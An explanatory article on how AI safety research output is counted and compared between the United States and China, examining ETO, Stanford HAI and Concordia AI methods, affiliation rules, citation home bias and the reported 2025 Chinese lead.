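# Where AI safety research is published: the United States, China and the small output of each institution

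## What counts as an AI safety paper, and which country does it belong to?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm through malfunction, misuse, or the pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. It covers problems ranging from image classifiers that fail in fog to language models that mislead their users. Most of it appears in journal articles, conference papers and preprints, which are papers posted online before or without peer review. The field has no journal of record and no agreed boundary, so anyone comparing countries' output must first decide which papers to count.

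Three organisations publish paper counts that cover the United States, China or both. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers the whole world and the widest range of subjects. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) counts papers at six conferences for its yearly AI Index. Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation in Beijing, tracks Chinese research on the risks of the most capable models. The three totals differ widely, mostly because the organisations count different things.

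### Finding the papers

ETO starts from the Merged Academic Corpus, more than 280 million scholarly articles drawn from five databases, including arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus, software merges duplicate records, so a preprint and its later journal version should normally count once. One classifier, trained on the subject tags of arXiv papers, identifies articles about AI among those that date from 2010 or later and have an English title or abstract. A second classifier identifies articles about safety. ETO counts an article as an AI safety paper if both classifiers select it.

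ETO's *How we define AI safety* gives a deliberately broad definition, covering any research that aims to make AI systems do their intended job, with few harmful side effects, once people use them in the real world. This includes work on robustness (whether a system copes with unfamiliar or hostile inputs), explainability, unwanted bias, the monitoring and control of AI systems, and alignment (getting a system to act on human values and intentions). ETO leaves out most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, philosophical argument about what fairness is, and studies of the research field itself. Policy papers seldom qualify because they usually concern developers' incentives. ETO also excludes research on using AI to catch criminals or network intruders, since the danger there does not come from the AI. It excludes articles on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise governments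 because it counts only side effects that follow directly from what a deployed system does.

To train the safety classifier, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as relevant or not. Other CSET researchers, using the same written definition, independently marked 256 of them and agreed with the ETO staff 75% of the time. ETO then wrote 83 rules of thumb, most of them based on keywords or dates, and used them to put rough labels on the 2,806 articles and 15,000 others. Finally, it fitted a statistical model to the rough labels.

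According to the human labels, 73.1% of the articles the model flagged were safety articles (its precision), and it flagged 79.8% of all the safety articles (its recall). Of every 1,000 articles it flags, then, about 731 are safety articles and 269 are not. Since those 731 are 79.8% of the true total, that total is about 916 (731 / 0.798), and the model has missed about 185. These errors partly cancel, leaving the model's count about 9% too high.

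That arithmetic holds only if the test articles resemble the whole corpus, and they probably do not. ETO drew some of its hand-labelled articles from conferences and workshops close to safety. *Still a drop in the bucket*, an ETO blog post on data to 2023, put safety at only about 2% of all AI research. When safety articles are rarer, false positives make up a larger share of the articles the model flags, so its precision in practice is likely lower than 73%. ETO also gives a single pair of error rates for all articles, so any comparison of China with the United States depends on the model erring equally often on both countries' articles.

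The requirement of an English title or abstract excludes work that exists only in Chinese. ETO once had better coverage of Chinese journals but, like many organisations outside China, has lost access to them, and it asks readers to treat its Chinese figures with particular caution. Its data exclude unpublished company and military research, and may also be materially incomplete for the latest two years because the underlying databases are updated with a delay.

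Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers a much smaller set of papers, those that six conferences accepted between 2019 and 2025. Four of these are large general conferences on AI and machine learning (AAAI, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS). The two smaller, specialised ones are AIES, on AI, ethics and society, and FAccT, on fairness, accountability and transparency. The AI Index team searched the conference websites for keywords under four headings: privacy and data governance, fairness and bias, transparency and explainability, and security and safety. People checked the papers that matched the most ambiguous keywords, such as "bias", and the team used a language model to check the rest by title and abstract. The team classed the remaining papers as Responsible AI papers and counted 1,521 of them for 2025.

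Stanford HAI publishes no error rate, but its published keyword lists give some idea of where the errors lie. They contain "safety", "interpretability" and "red teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults), but not "alignment", "robustness" or "reward", so a paper about a model with the wrong goals is counted only if it uses another listed word. They also contain "differential privacy" and "fraud detection", subjects that ETO's definition mostly excludes. At FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, the search matched only 67% of the papers in 2025. Some of the remaining third may fall outside the four headings, but it is hard to believe that all of them do.

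*The State of AI Safety in China* (Concordia AI, 2024) has a narrower subject than either. It covers frontier AI safety, meaning the risks of highly capable general-purpose models and of specialised systems with dangerous abilities, such as models for bioengineering. Concordia AI collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially, and kept those that studied large models or models for scientific research. It concedes that this rule excludes many safety-relevant papers on smaller models. It counted about six papers a month in the first seven months and nearly 15 a month in the next six, or roughly 130 in all. Under ETO's broad definition, China produces more than 1,000 a year.

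Concordia AI reports no error rate for its selection of papers. A larger limitation is that its database includes only Chinese work. The database can show whether Chinese frontier research is growing and which subjects are most common (alignment, in 2024), but not China's share of the worldwide total. In July 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced a new edition of the report.

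Suppose an English-language radiology journal publishes an article by researchers in Shanghai on making a small image classifier explain its diagnoses. ETO should count it, but Stanford HAI will not, because it appeared in a journal, and Concordia AI will not, because the model is small. If NeurIPS then accepts the same group's paper on differential privacy for small models, Stanford HAI will count it, but ETO and Concordia AI most likely will not.

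### One Chinese word for safety and security

Vocabulary also complicates the comparison, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. English-speaking researchers usually distinguish AI safety, which guards against harm that an AI system may cause by accident or through misuse, from AI security, which protects the system from attackers. The usual Chinese term for the field, *rengong zhineng anquan*, covers both. Concordia AI translates it as "AI safety/security" where the meaning is ambiguous. The newsletter ChinAI uses the same slash in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, its translation of a paper by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute.

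The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and this can mislead readers. Concordia AI found that several influential Chinese industry associations had set up projects or committees on AI *anquan*, which dealt mainly with content and data security. A reader who saw only the translation "safety" would think their work was closer to frontier AI safety than it is. A similar problem can arise with papers, since a Chinese author writing an English abstract must choose one word or the other, and that choice affects which keyword searches find the paper.

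Each organisation draws the line between safety and security differently. Concordia AI leaves out the protection of data, computing facilities and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but includes hostile inputs and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or weapons. ETO also includes work on hostile inputs, but excludes work that uses AI to detect intruders. Stanford HAI puts security and safety under a single heading, its largest, with 641 papers in 2025. Because it combines the two, that heading is close in meaning to *anquan*, but its total doesn't distinguish papers on keeping a model honest from those on keeping hackers out.

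### Giving each paper a country

A paper's country depends on its authors' affiliations, the institutions they name on the paper. ETO's *Documentation* for the Research Almanac, the online tool where it publishes its counts, sets out the rule that an article counts for a country if at least one author lists an organisation there. Nationality doesn't matter, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford adds to the American count. If she later moves to Tsinghua University in Beijing, her new papers count for China, while her old ones still count for the United States.

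Suppose two authors at Tsinghua, one at Stanford and one at Oxford write a paper together. ETO counts it as one full article for each university and one for each country: China, the United States and the United Kingdom. The second Tsinghua author does not increase the count for Tsinghua or China. The paper adds one to the world total but three to the sum of the national counts. Bibliometricians call this method whole counting. Fractional counting would instead give each country a third of a paper.

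Whole counting lowers the ratio between two countries' paper counts when they often work together. If the United States had 300 papers of its own and China had 100, the ratio would be three to one. Adding 100 joint papers would raise the counts to 400 and 200. The gap would still be 200 papers, but the ratio would fall to two to one.

Stanford HAI does not state how it assigns papers to countries. It appears to use whole counting, which credits a paper in full to each country involved, because the counts for the ten leading places in 2025 add up to 1,811 when there were only 1,521 papers. Concordia AI instead tests whether Chinese authors made a substantial contribution, which requires judging who did the work.

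### Missing addresses, Hong Kong and foreign laboratories

Many records lack a usable address. In ETO's corpus, 21% of articles have no author data, and 28% of the distinct organisations have no country. ETO counts such articles in the world total but may be unable to credit them to any country, which lowers every country's share. Preprints are a likely source of these gaps. infoDOCKET reported the first open set of affiliation data for all of arXiv only in 2026, after a research team extracted it with a small language model.

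ETO's current tables for 2019 to 2024 imply a world total of roughly 56,000 AI safety papers. The ten leading countries have about 32,000, counting joint papers more than once. The tenth country has 931, so it would take at least 25 more countries of that size to make up the rest. It is much more likely that many thousands of papers are not assigned to any country, and it is unknown how many of those are Chinese or American.

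Hong Kong is part of China, but Stanford HAI lists it separately, and it ranked fifth in 2025. ETO uses "country" for any place with its own code in the international standard ISO 3166-1. Hong Kong has one, so its universities probably fall outside ETO's Chinese figure too, although ETO says only that such territories "may or may not appear" separately. Concordia AI, however, includes work led by a professor at the University of Hong Kong in its survey of Chinese research. Adding Hong Kong's count to mainland China's would not give an exact total, because a paper with authors in both would count twice.

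Companies with laboratories abroad are even harder to assign to a country. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its owner, Alphabet, is American. ETO does not merge subsidiaries into their parents, and it takes each organisation's country from the Research Organization Registry (ROR), an open list of research organisations and their locations. ROR has a separate record for *Google (United Kingdom)*, with a London address and Google (United States) as its parent. COKI, a project that tracks open-access publishing, also treats DeepMind as a British institution on its page *Google DeepMind (United Kingdom)*. Under these rules, a paper by DeepMind's London staff should count for the United Kingdom.

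That is an inference, and ETO's tables give some reason to doubt it. DeepMind is not among the ten leading companies, where 76 papers are enough for tenth place, while Google is first with 363 and is listed as American. Some of DeepMind's papers may therefore be counted as Google's, and so as American.

The same problem arises with company research groups. Concordia AI names 11 key Chinese research groups in frontier safety. One is the Responsible AI team at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, though the researchers who did the relevant work were in the United States. Another is Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's laboratory with its main office in Beijing. Under ETO's method, either group's papers could be counted as American or Chinese, depending on which affiliations the authors listed and which registry entries the software matched to them.

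| Source | Definition | Period | Unit counted | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI safety paper: broad, including robustness, bias, explainability and alignment | 2019–2024 | Article with an English title or abstract, once for each country and institution | Work only in Chinese; papers without affiliations |
| Stanford HAI | Responsible AI paper: keywords on privacy, fairness, transparency, or security and safety | 2019–2025 | Accepted paper at six conferences, apparently once for each country | Journals, preprints and all other conferences |
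| Concordia AI | Frontier AI safety: risks of the most capable models | April 2023–May 2024 (2024 edition) | Paper or preprint with a substantial Chinese contribution | Every other country; research on smaller models |

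## How much AI safety research comes from the United States and from China?

Between 2019 and 2024, authors at American organisations contributed to 11,829 AI safety papers, or 21% of the world total, according to ETO. Authors at Chinese organisations contributed to 6,772, or 12%. Germany was third, with 2,588. These figures use ETO's broad definition of safety and are the latest in its *Research Almanac*, which it last updated in August 2026.

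| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Share of world total | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Highly cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 48.1 | 1,643 |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 35.5 | 916 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 32.3 | 264 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 37.8 | 313 |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 13.0 | 100 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 39.8 | 209 |
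| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 50.9 | 230 |
| France | 1,159 | 2% | 109% | 32.0 | 99 or fewer |
| Italy | 1,047 | 2% | 176% | 25.5 | 100 |
| Japan | 931 | 2% | 130% | 26.9 | 99 or fewer |

### How fast each country is growing

Between 2019 and 2024, American output rose by 66%, an average of about 11% a year, and Chinese output rose by 365%, an average of about 36% a year.

China's output grew much faster, so the two countries were closer by 2024 than the six-year totals indicate. ETO's summary tables give no yearly counts, but the totals and growth rates allow a rough estimate. If each country's output grew at a steady rate, the United States went from about 1,500 papers in 2019 to 2,500 in 2024, and China went from about 460 to 2,100. The ratio of American to Chinese papers would have fallen from 3.3 to 1.2.

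Growth was probably not steady, since ETO noted an especially big jump worldwide in 2023. The United States would have published about 1.1 times as much as China in 2024 if all the growth in both countries came in 2023, and about 1.6 times as much if it all came in 2020. China could even have been slightly ahead in 2024 if American growth came early and Chinese growth late. The totals don't show whether it was, but they make it hard to believe that the United States still published twice as much as China.

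India's output grew by 1,481%, or nearly sixteenfold, which is about 74% a year. The same steady-growth estimate gives India only about 65 papers in 2019 but 1,000 in 2024, which would put it well ahead of Germany and the United Kingdom, at roughly 600 each. Other researchers cite the Indian papers much less often, though, and only 4% of them are among the 10% of articles with the most citations in their year.

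### Why the American share fell from 40% to 21%

ETO has released countries' shares of AI safety research three times, each time for a six-year period. It published *The state of global AI safety research* in April 2024 and a follow-up post in April 2025, and updated the figures again in 2026.

| Release | Years covered | Articles worldwide | US share | Chinese share | US-to-China ratio | US share of highly cited | Chinese share of highly cited |
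|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 3.3 | 58% | 20% |
| 2025 | 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 2.5 | 44% | 18% |
| 2026 | 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 1.75 | 30% | 16% |

In these figures, the American share almost halved in two years, while China's did not change. This is not a reliable description of what researchers did, because each six-year window shares five years with the next, so the average should change slowly.

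Between its 2025 and 2026 releases, ETO must have removed, reclassified or reassigned at least 1,700 papers that it had previously credited to the United States, and probably nearer 3,000. In the 2025 release, 30% of 45,000 articles, or about 13,500, were American. The 2026 release has 11,829 American papers, about 1,700 fewer, although the window had only dropped 2018 and added 2024. If ETO had left its older records alone, American authors would have had to publish 1,700 fewer safety papers in 2024 than in 2018. But ETO's own growth figure has American output rising by two thirds from 2019 to 2024.

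The likely cause of the fall from 30% to 21% is a change in ETO's affiliation data. *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, an October 2025 post about the Merged Academic Corpus, explains that ETO had replaced most of its suppliers' affiliation data with the results of its own matching software. This added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and corrected others, and ETO warned that some publication counts had gone down as a result. ETO also removed data from Web of Science, a commercial citation index, which reduced the number of publications in the corpus by about 7%. It found that loss roughly uniform across regions and fields, so the removal should have lowered the counts without changing the shares much. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, which introduced the 2026 release, confirms that the new figures use the revised affiliations. ETO has not published the corrections by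 country, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the fall they explain.

The earlier fall, from 40% to 30%, is harder to explain. Between the 2024 and 2025 releases, the world total rose by 15,000 articles, but the American count rose by only about 1,500, a tenth of the increase. The corpus's change log lists no rebuilding of affiliations between the two posts. Articles without usable addresses may have contributed to the fall, but on their own they should have lowered the Chinese share too, and it stayed at 12%. If they did contribute, either Chinese output grew fast enough to offset their effect, or most of the affected articles were American.

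The classifiers may also have changed. The log lists no new safety classifier, but ETO did change the language model behind its general AI classifier, which every safety paper must also pass. The documentation does not give the date of that change.

The growth rates within the 2026 release are better evidence of a real shift, because ETO processed all six years with the same software. They imply that the US-to-China ratio fell by nearly two thirds between 2019 and 2024, whatever level it started from. They also help to explain why China's share stayed flat while its output grew quickly. In the 2025 release, safety research worldwide grew by 312% in five years, or about 33% a year, so China roughly kept pace at 36% a year while the United States fell behind at 11%. Most of the share that the United States lost therefore went to India and other countries, to articles with no known country,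 and to corrections, rather than to China.

### What the citation counts can show

American safety papers average 48.1 citations and Chinese ones 35.5. Part of the gap is due to the papers' age rather than their quality, because recent papers have had little time to collect citations. On the steady-growth estimate, 55% of the Chinese papers date from 2023 or 2024, against 40% of the American ones.

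A small number of highly cited papers also raises both national averages substantially. The 1,643 highly cited American articles average 235.3 citations, and the 916 Chinese ones average 171.8. These articles account for about three quarters of the gap between the two averages. The remaining papers, more than 85% of each country's output, average about 18 citations in the United States and 14 in China.

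The highly cited category, which covers the most cited tenth of articles, allows a fairer comparison because ETO ranks each article only against others from the same year. It includes 13.9% of American safety papers and 13.5% of Chinese ones. The United States has 30% of the papers in the category and China has 16%, almost entirely because the United States publishes more. The most successful American papers still draw more citations than the most successful Chinese ones. In Australia, 19% of safety papers are highly cited, a higher share than in either country, though Australia publishes far fewer.

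Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) found a less favourable result for China in *Whose fairness?*, which covers a narrower subject, bias in AI systems. They collected 692 papers, mostly from 2015 onwards, and compared countries by median citations per paper, which a few famous papers cannot distort. The American median was 13, behind Canada's 21 and the United Kingdom's 14. China and India had the lowest medians of the larger producers. The Chinese median is based on only about 50 to 60 papers. Many of these are on language models, a recent topic, so the median may also be low because the papers have had less time to be cited.

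Another weakness of comparing countries by citations is that researchers tend to cite their compatriots. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) measured this home bias in *Paper tiger?* for 3.75 million articles in leading journals across 20 scientific fields. They took the share of a country's citations that came from the country itself and subtracted its share of the world's publications, since a country with many researchers will often cite itself by chance alone. China received 57.2% of its citations from home, 42.3 percentage points more than its share of publications. The American figures were 37.1% and 15.9 points. Adjusting for home bias moved China from second place in total citations to fourth, behind the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany.

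Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared the real home share with the share after randomly shuffling the citation links among more than 44 million publications, keeping the publication years and each paper's number of references and citations fixed. Chinese researchers still cited one another more than expected by chance, but no more so than researchers in other large countries, and the excess had been shrinking for about fifteen years.

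The two studies disagree partly because they calculate bias differently. Qiu and colleagues subtract the expected share of home citations from the actual share, while Deng and colleagues divide the actual share by the expected one. Suppose chance predicts that a small country will receive 5% of its citations from home and it receives 20%, while a large country is expected to receive 30% and receives 60%. The large country is more biased by subtraction (30 points against 15), but the small one is more biased by division (a ratio of 4 against 2). The highest possible ratio also falls as a country's expected share grows, and is about 3.3 for a country with an expected share of 30%. This may explain some of the decline that Deng and colleagues found in China's ratio.

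The choice between subtracting and dividing cannot explain the whole disagreement. Dividing the figures of Qiu and colleagues instead of subtracting them gives India a ratio of about 7.4, China 3.8 and the United States 1.75, so China drops below India but stays well above the United States. The rest of the disagreement must come from the choice of journals and how each team calculated what to expect by chance. Deng and colleagues also point out that researchers in a country that leads a field have good reason to cite work from their own country, since much of the best work is done there.

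Counting only foreign citations would also give a biased measure. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) modelled citations between 3,794 cities and found that foreign researchers cite Chinese work less than the model predicts and American work more. Chinese researchers cite American papers far more readily than Americans cite Chinese ones. Home bias raises Chinese citation counts while neglect abroad lowers them, and it is not clear which effect is larger.

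None of these studies of national bias isolates AI safety. If the shares of citations from the home country that Qiu and colleagues found also applied to safety research, a Chinese safety paper would average about 15 foreign citations and an American one about 30. The American paper would then have twice as many citations from abroad, compared with a third more when all citations are counted. This calculation illustrates how much could depend on home bias and is not an estimate. The citation data support the more modest claim that Chinese safety papers are not a mass of ignored, low-quality work, but they do not establish which country's papers are better. ETO advises against using its counts alone to decide which country is ahead.

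### Europe

Europe as a whole publishes more AI safety research than China by most of ETO's figures. European authors contributed to 19% of the articles in the 2024 release and 18% in the 2025 release, compared with 12% for China in both. China led by a smaller margin among highly cited articles, with 20% and then 18%, compared with 15% and then 17% for Europe. ETO cautioned that its numbers are too imprecise for changes of a couple of points to mean much.

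The published tables for 2019–2024 list only individual countries. Germany, the United Kingdom, France and Italy add up to 7,265 articles, more than China's 6,772. That total counts joint papers among the four more than once, but it also leaves out every other European country, so Europe probably remains ahead of China over the whole period. It is unlikely to stay ahead, because output in the four countries grew by 109% to 176%, faster than in the United States but much more slowly than in China. Assuming steady growth, the four published about 1,800 papers in 2024, against China's 2,100.

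Europe's position is stronger in research on bias. Shrestha and colleagues counted 389 papers with American authors, 79 with British, 60 with Chinese and 60 with German. That is more than six American papers for every Chinese one, compared with fewer than two in ETO's data. Chinese authors contributed about 19% of the papers on language models and the same share of those on recommender systems, but only 1.5% of those on general methods for defining and reducing unfairness, the largest topic. Some of the gap may arise because the databases searched index mainly English-language work. Even so, the balance between countries depends a good deal on which part of AI safety one counts.

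### Papers with both American and Chinese authors

China is also the most common foreign partner of American safety researchers. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) found in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 and has ranked first since, although they left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete. Most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

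China can be America's largest research partner and still write fewer papers with it than expected for a country of its size, because China has so many researchers. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, compared the joint papers of each pair of countries with the number expected if countries chose partners at random, given how much each collaborates overall. Their data cover nearly two million papers from all of AI, published between 1990 and 2021. Joint work between the United States and China increased from 2000 onwards but fell further and further short of the expected number. Wu and colleagues likewise found that, across all of science, the two countries' tendency to work together has weakened since 2015.

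Gallo and colleagues also found that the United Kingdom and Germany drew closer to the United States and away from China, while France, Italy and the Netherlands drew closer to both. The large European producers collaborated heavily with their smaller neighbours but not especially with one another.

Patterns of international co-authorship in safety research may differ from those in AI as a whole, and they vary between safety topics. Among the bias papers that Shrestha and colleagues studied, Americans wrote 29 with British co-authors, 17 with Canadians, 14 with Germans and only 13 with Chinese. If China is still the United States' leading partner across safety research in the broad sense, their joint work is presumably concentrated in other areas, such as robustness.

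ETO counts a paper with both American and Chinese authors in full for each country, which also narrows the ratio between them, though probably only modestly. If as many as 1,000 of the papers from 2019 to 2024 were joint, about 15% of the Chinese total, excluding them would leave 10,829 American papers and 5,772 Chinese papers, a ratio of about 1.9 instead of 1.75.

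## Did China overtake the United States in 2025?

China overtook the United States in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). Authors in China contributed to 812 of the Responsible AI papers that the six conferences accepted that year, compared with 394 for authors in the United States. In 2024, the United States had led by 788 to 322.

The total number of these papers rose by 19%, from 1,278 in 2024 to 1,521 in 2025. The number of papers with American authors fell by exactly half, while the number with Chinese authors rose to two and a half times its earlier level. The American share fell from 62% to 26%, and the Chinese share rose from 25% to 53%.

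The United States still leads in total papers from 2019 to 2025. Stanford HAI gives no exact totals, but its yearly figures and previous edition imply roughly 3,700 American papers and 2,000 Chinese ones. If China continued to publish 418 more papers a year than the United States, as it did in 2025, it would need about four more years to match the American total.

Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's overall lead in AI publications and citations. That lead alone does not explain the reversal well, because China already had it in 2024, when the United States was well ahead in Responsible AI.

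### Two different sets of figures for 2024

The previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), gave lower counts for 2024, with 669 papers for the United States and 268 for China.

| Place | 2024, first published | 2024, revised | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 268 | 322 | 812 |
| United States | 669 | 788 | 394 |
| Singapore | 39 | not given | 112 |
| United Kingdom | 67 | not given | 103 |
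| Hong Kong | 46 | not given | 98 |
| Australia | 31 or fewer | not given | 84 |
| Germany | 80 | not given | 68 |
| South Korea | 31 or fewer | not given | 57 |
| Canada | 55 | not given | 54 |
| Italy | 31 or fewer | not given | 29 |
| All papers | 1,278 | 1,278 | 1,521 |

The revision raised the American figure by 18% and the Chinese figure by 20%. The total of 1,278 papers and the count for each topic did not change, so the AI Index team must have changed how it credited papers to countries rather than found more papers. Neither edition explains the method, and the newer one does not mention the revision.

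The revision may have happened because the team began counting a paper once for each topic it covers. The four topic counts for 2024 add up to 1,470, which is 15% more than the number of papers, a difference close to the size of the revision. Better affiliation data could have had a similar effect. The revision does not explain the reversal, because the United States still led by about 2.5 to one in the revised 2024 figures.

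The older edition has another odd shift, with the American share falling from 79% in 2019–2023 to 52% in 2024. The 79% comes from subtracting the 2024 papers from the American total of 3,158 for 2019–2024, which leaves 2,489 of the 3,150 papers published in the first five years. The British share fell from 13% to 5% between the same periods. Both countries may have lost that much ground in a single year, but it is more likely that the counts for different years are not comparable. Stanford HAI described the geographic distribution as relatively consistent since 2019, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

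Yearly counts would help to show whether 2025 is out of line with earlier years. The 2025 edition charted American, Chinese and European papers by year, but the 2026 edition dropped the chart. For the 2024 counts, it refers readers to a map that shows only the combined total for seven years. No one appears to have published a correction or an independent recount.

### Could a change of method have produced the Chinese lead?

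The 2025 and 2026 editions list the same keywords in their appendices. People checked every paper that the keyword search found for the 2025 edition, but a language model did part of the checking for the 2026 edition. The totals for 2019 to 2024 are identical in both editions, which suggests that the team used the new procedure only on the 2025 papers.

The language model screened papers by title and abstract, so it could have lowered the American count only by rejecting papers on subjects that Americans favour. Screening may have been stricter at AIES, where the share of papers that qualified fell from 63% to 55%. The share barely changed at FAccT, from 69% to 67%, and the number of papers on fairness and bias rose by 13% across all six conferences. The largest proportional fall was at AAAI, from 13% to 8%, but Stanford HAI does not say which countries those papers came from. Even so, screening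 seems unlikely to explain why the American count halved while the Chinese count more than doubled.

Whole counting cannot explain the lead either. Some papers must count for more than one place, because the counts for the ten leading places add up to 1,811, which exceeds even the sum of the four topic counts, 1,756. But each joint American and Chinese paper adds one to both countries' counts, so removing these papers would leave the gap at 418 and widen the ratio.

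A count by first author would be a useful check because it assigns each paper to only one country. South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reported that the analyst Lopushanskyy counted papers at a global AI conference both ways, using whole counting by institution for his widely shared chart and first authors for a separate ranking. Nobody seems to have done the same for Responsible AI papers.

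Someone may also have swapped the American and Chinese figures for 2025. The true counts would then be 812 for the United States, up 3% from 788, and 394 for China, up 22% from 322, both unremarkable changes. But the only evidence for a swap is this pattern in four numbers, and the rest of the table counts against it. Singapore's total nearly tripled, Hong Kong's doubled and Australia's rose to at least 2.7 times its earlier level. Even if the 2024 figures for these places need raising by a fifth, as China's did, all three grew by more than three quarters. Many researchers there write papers with colleagues in mainland China, so a surge of Chinese papers would have raised their counts too, while a swap would not have affected them.

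The American count fell by exactly half, from 788 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, probably by coincidence. The earlier edition had already put the 2024 count at 669, so 788 is unlikely to be the 2025 figure doubled by mistake.

### Evidence of a real surge

Other data confirm that Chinese researchers gained a lot of ground at NeurIPS, one of the six conferences. *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* (Praas, Balland and colleagues, 2025) compared all the papers accepted in 2024 and 2025, and found that China had become the largest contributor and that its contribution was growing faster than any other region's.

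*NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, from the conference statistics website Paper Copilot, also puts China ahead, with 12,046 authorships to 9,058 for the United States. An authorship is one author's name on one paper, so a paper with five authors from China counts five times. China's figure probably includes Hong Kong, because the Chinese University of Hong Kong has 439 authorships but Hong Kong has no entry of its own. Tsinghua University rose from 559 authorships in 2024 to 859 in 2025, while Google fell from 677 to 550.

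*Countries Contributing to ICLR 2025*, by jmsallan, ranks the United States ahead of China at another of the six conferences. But the ranking seems to combine several years of papers, so it does not contradict a Chinese lead in 2025 alone.

The conferences also grew. NeurIPS accepted 4,035 papers in 2024, according to Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2024 Venue Overview*, and 31% more in 2025. ICML acceptances rose by at least 11%, from 2,944 in 2024 to 3,260 in 2025, according to Paper Copilot's *ICML 2024 Venue Overview* and *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*. This growth made room for many more Chinese papers without displacing American ones. It helps explain why China's count rose, but makes the fall in the American count more puzzling.

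An exodus of researchers from the United States does not convincingly explain that fall. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found that the United States had largely kept the leading Chinese-born AI researchers who already worked there, although more now seemed to be staying in China from the start. Stanford HAI reports that 80% fewer AI researchers and developers moved to the United States in the latest year than in the year before. Fewer arrivals would slow the growth of American research, but would not halve the output of researchers already there within a year.

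### How far to trust the reversal

China's growth at the conferences is not enough to explain the reversal unless researchers also changed what they worked on. China overtook the United States at NeurIPS in 2025, so it was at best level there in 2024. The United States had 2.45 times as many Responsible AI papers as China in 2024, so if the two countries were level at NeurIPS that year, American researchers would have written them at 2.45 times the Chinese rate. In 2025, there were 1.33 Chinese authorships at NeurIPS for every American one. If the two rates had stayed the same, the United States would still have led in Responsible AI papers by about 1.8 to one.

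Stanford HAI instead puts China ahead by 2.1 to one. If that is right, Chinese researchers went from writing Responsible AI papers at 40% of the American rate to 155% of it in one year. This calculation is rough because it treats NeurIPS as typical of the six conferences and uses authorships as a stand-in for papers. The required change would be smaller if the United States had led at NeurIPS in 2024. But with the rates unchanged, China would have come out ahead in 2025 only if the American lead at NeurIPS had been more than 1.8 to one in 2024 and had disappeared within a year.

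A smaller shift is much more plausible. If American and Chinese researchers had written Responsible AI papers at the same rate in 2025, China would have led by about 1.3 to 1. If ETO's growth rates had continued for another year, the two countries would have been about level in 2025 across the much broader range of safety research that ETO covers.

China may well have overtaken the United States at these six conferences, and the gap almost certainly narrowed. The two-to-one margin is much less certain, and the reported halving of American output is the least credible part of the result. The counts of 812 papers for China and 394 for the United States are not good evidence that China produces twice as much Responsible AI research, at least until Stanford HAI explains how it assigns papers to countries or someone recounts them.

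### Security and safety alone

Even if China's overall lead is real, it may not extend to security and safety, the topic closest to AI safety in the narrower sense. That topic had 641 papers in 2025, compared with 462 for fairness and bias, 405 for transparency and explainability, and 248 for privacy and data governance. Stanford HAI describes security and safety as the fastest growing topic. It added the most papers, 120, but it grew by 23%, while privacy and data governance grew by 33%.

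Stanford HAI does not break these topics down by country, so the totals do not show which country led in security and safety. Of the 1,521 papers, 880 are under other topics, more than China's total of 812, so the United States could in principle have led in security and safety while trailing badly overall. If each country's share were the same in every topic, China would have had about 340 of the 641 security and safety papers and the United States about 165.

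The shares are unlikely to be that even, because regions differ in what they study. Praas and colleagues found that Europe specialises in explainable AI, and Shrestha and colleagues found very few Chinese authors on papers about general methods for reducing unfairness. If there are also very few on such papers at these conferences, more of China's papers must fall under the other headings, and its lead in security and safety could be larger than its lead overall.

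Some coverage has gone well beyond the data. *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026), from the newsletter China Innovation Watch (CIW), interpreted the result as a structural shift in research focus and said that Chinese institutions were increasingly publishing on alignment, bias, interpretability and governance. The AI Index has no figures for China on any of those subjects, and "alignment" is not among its keywords.

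## How large is the gap between China's AI research and its safety research?

China publishes far more AI research than the United States. According to Stanford HAI, China produced 17.8% of the world's AI publications in 2024 and the United States 7.3%, slightly behind India at 7.6%. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, puts both shares higher, at 35.9% for China and 12.0% for the United States in 2025.

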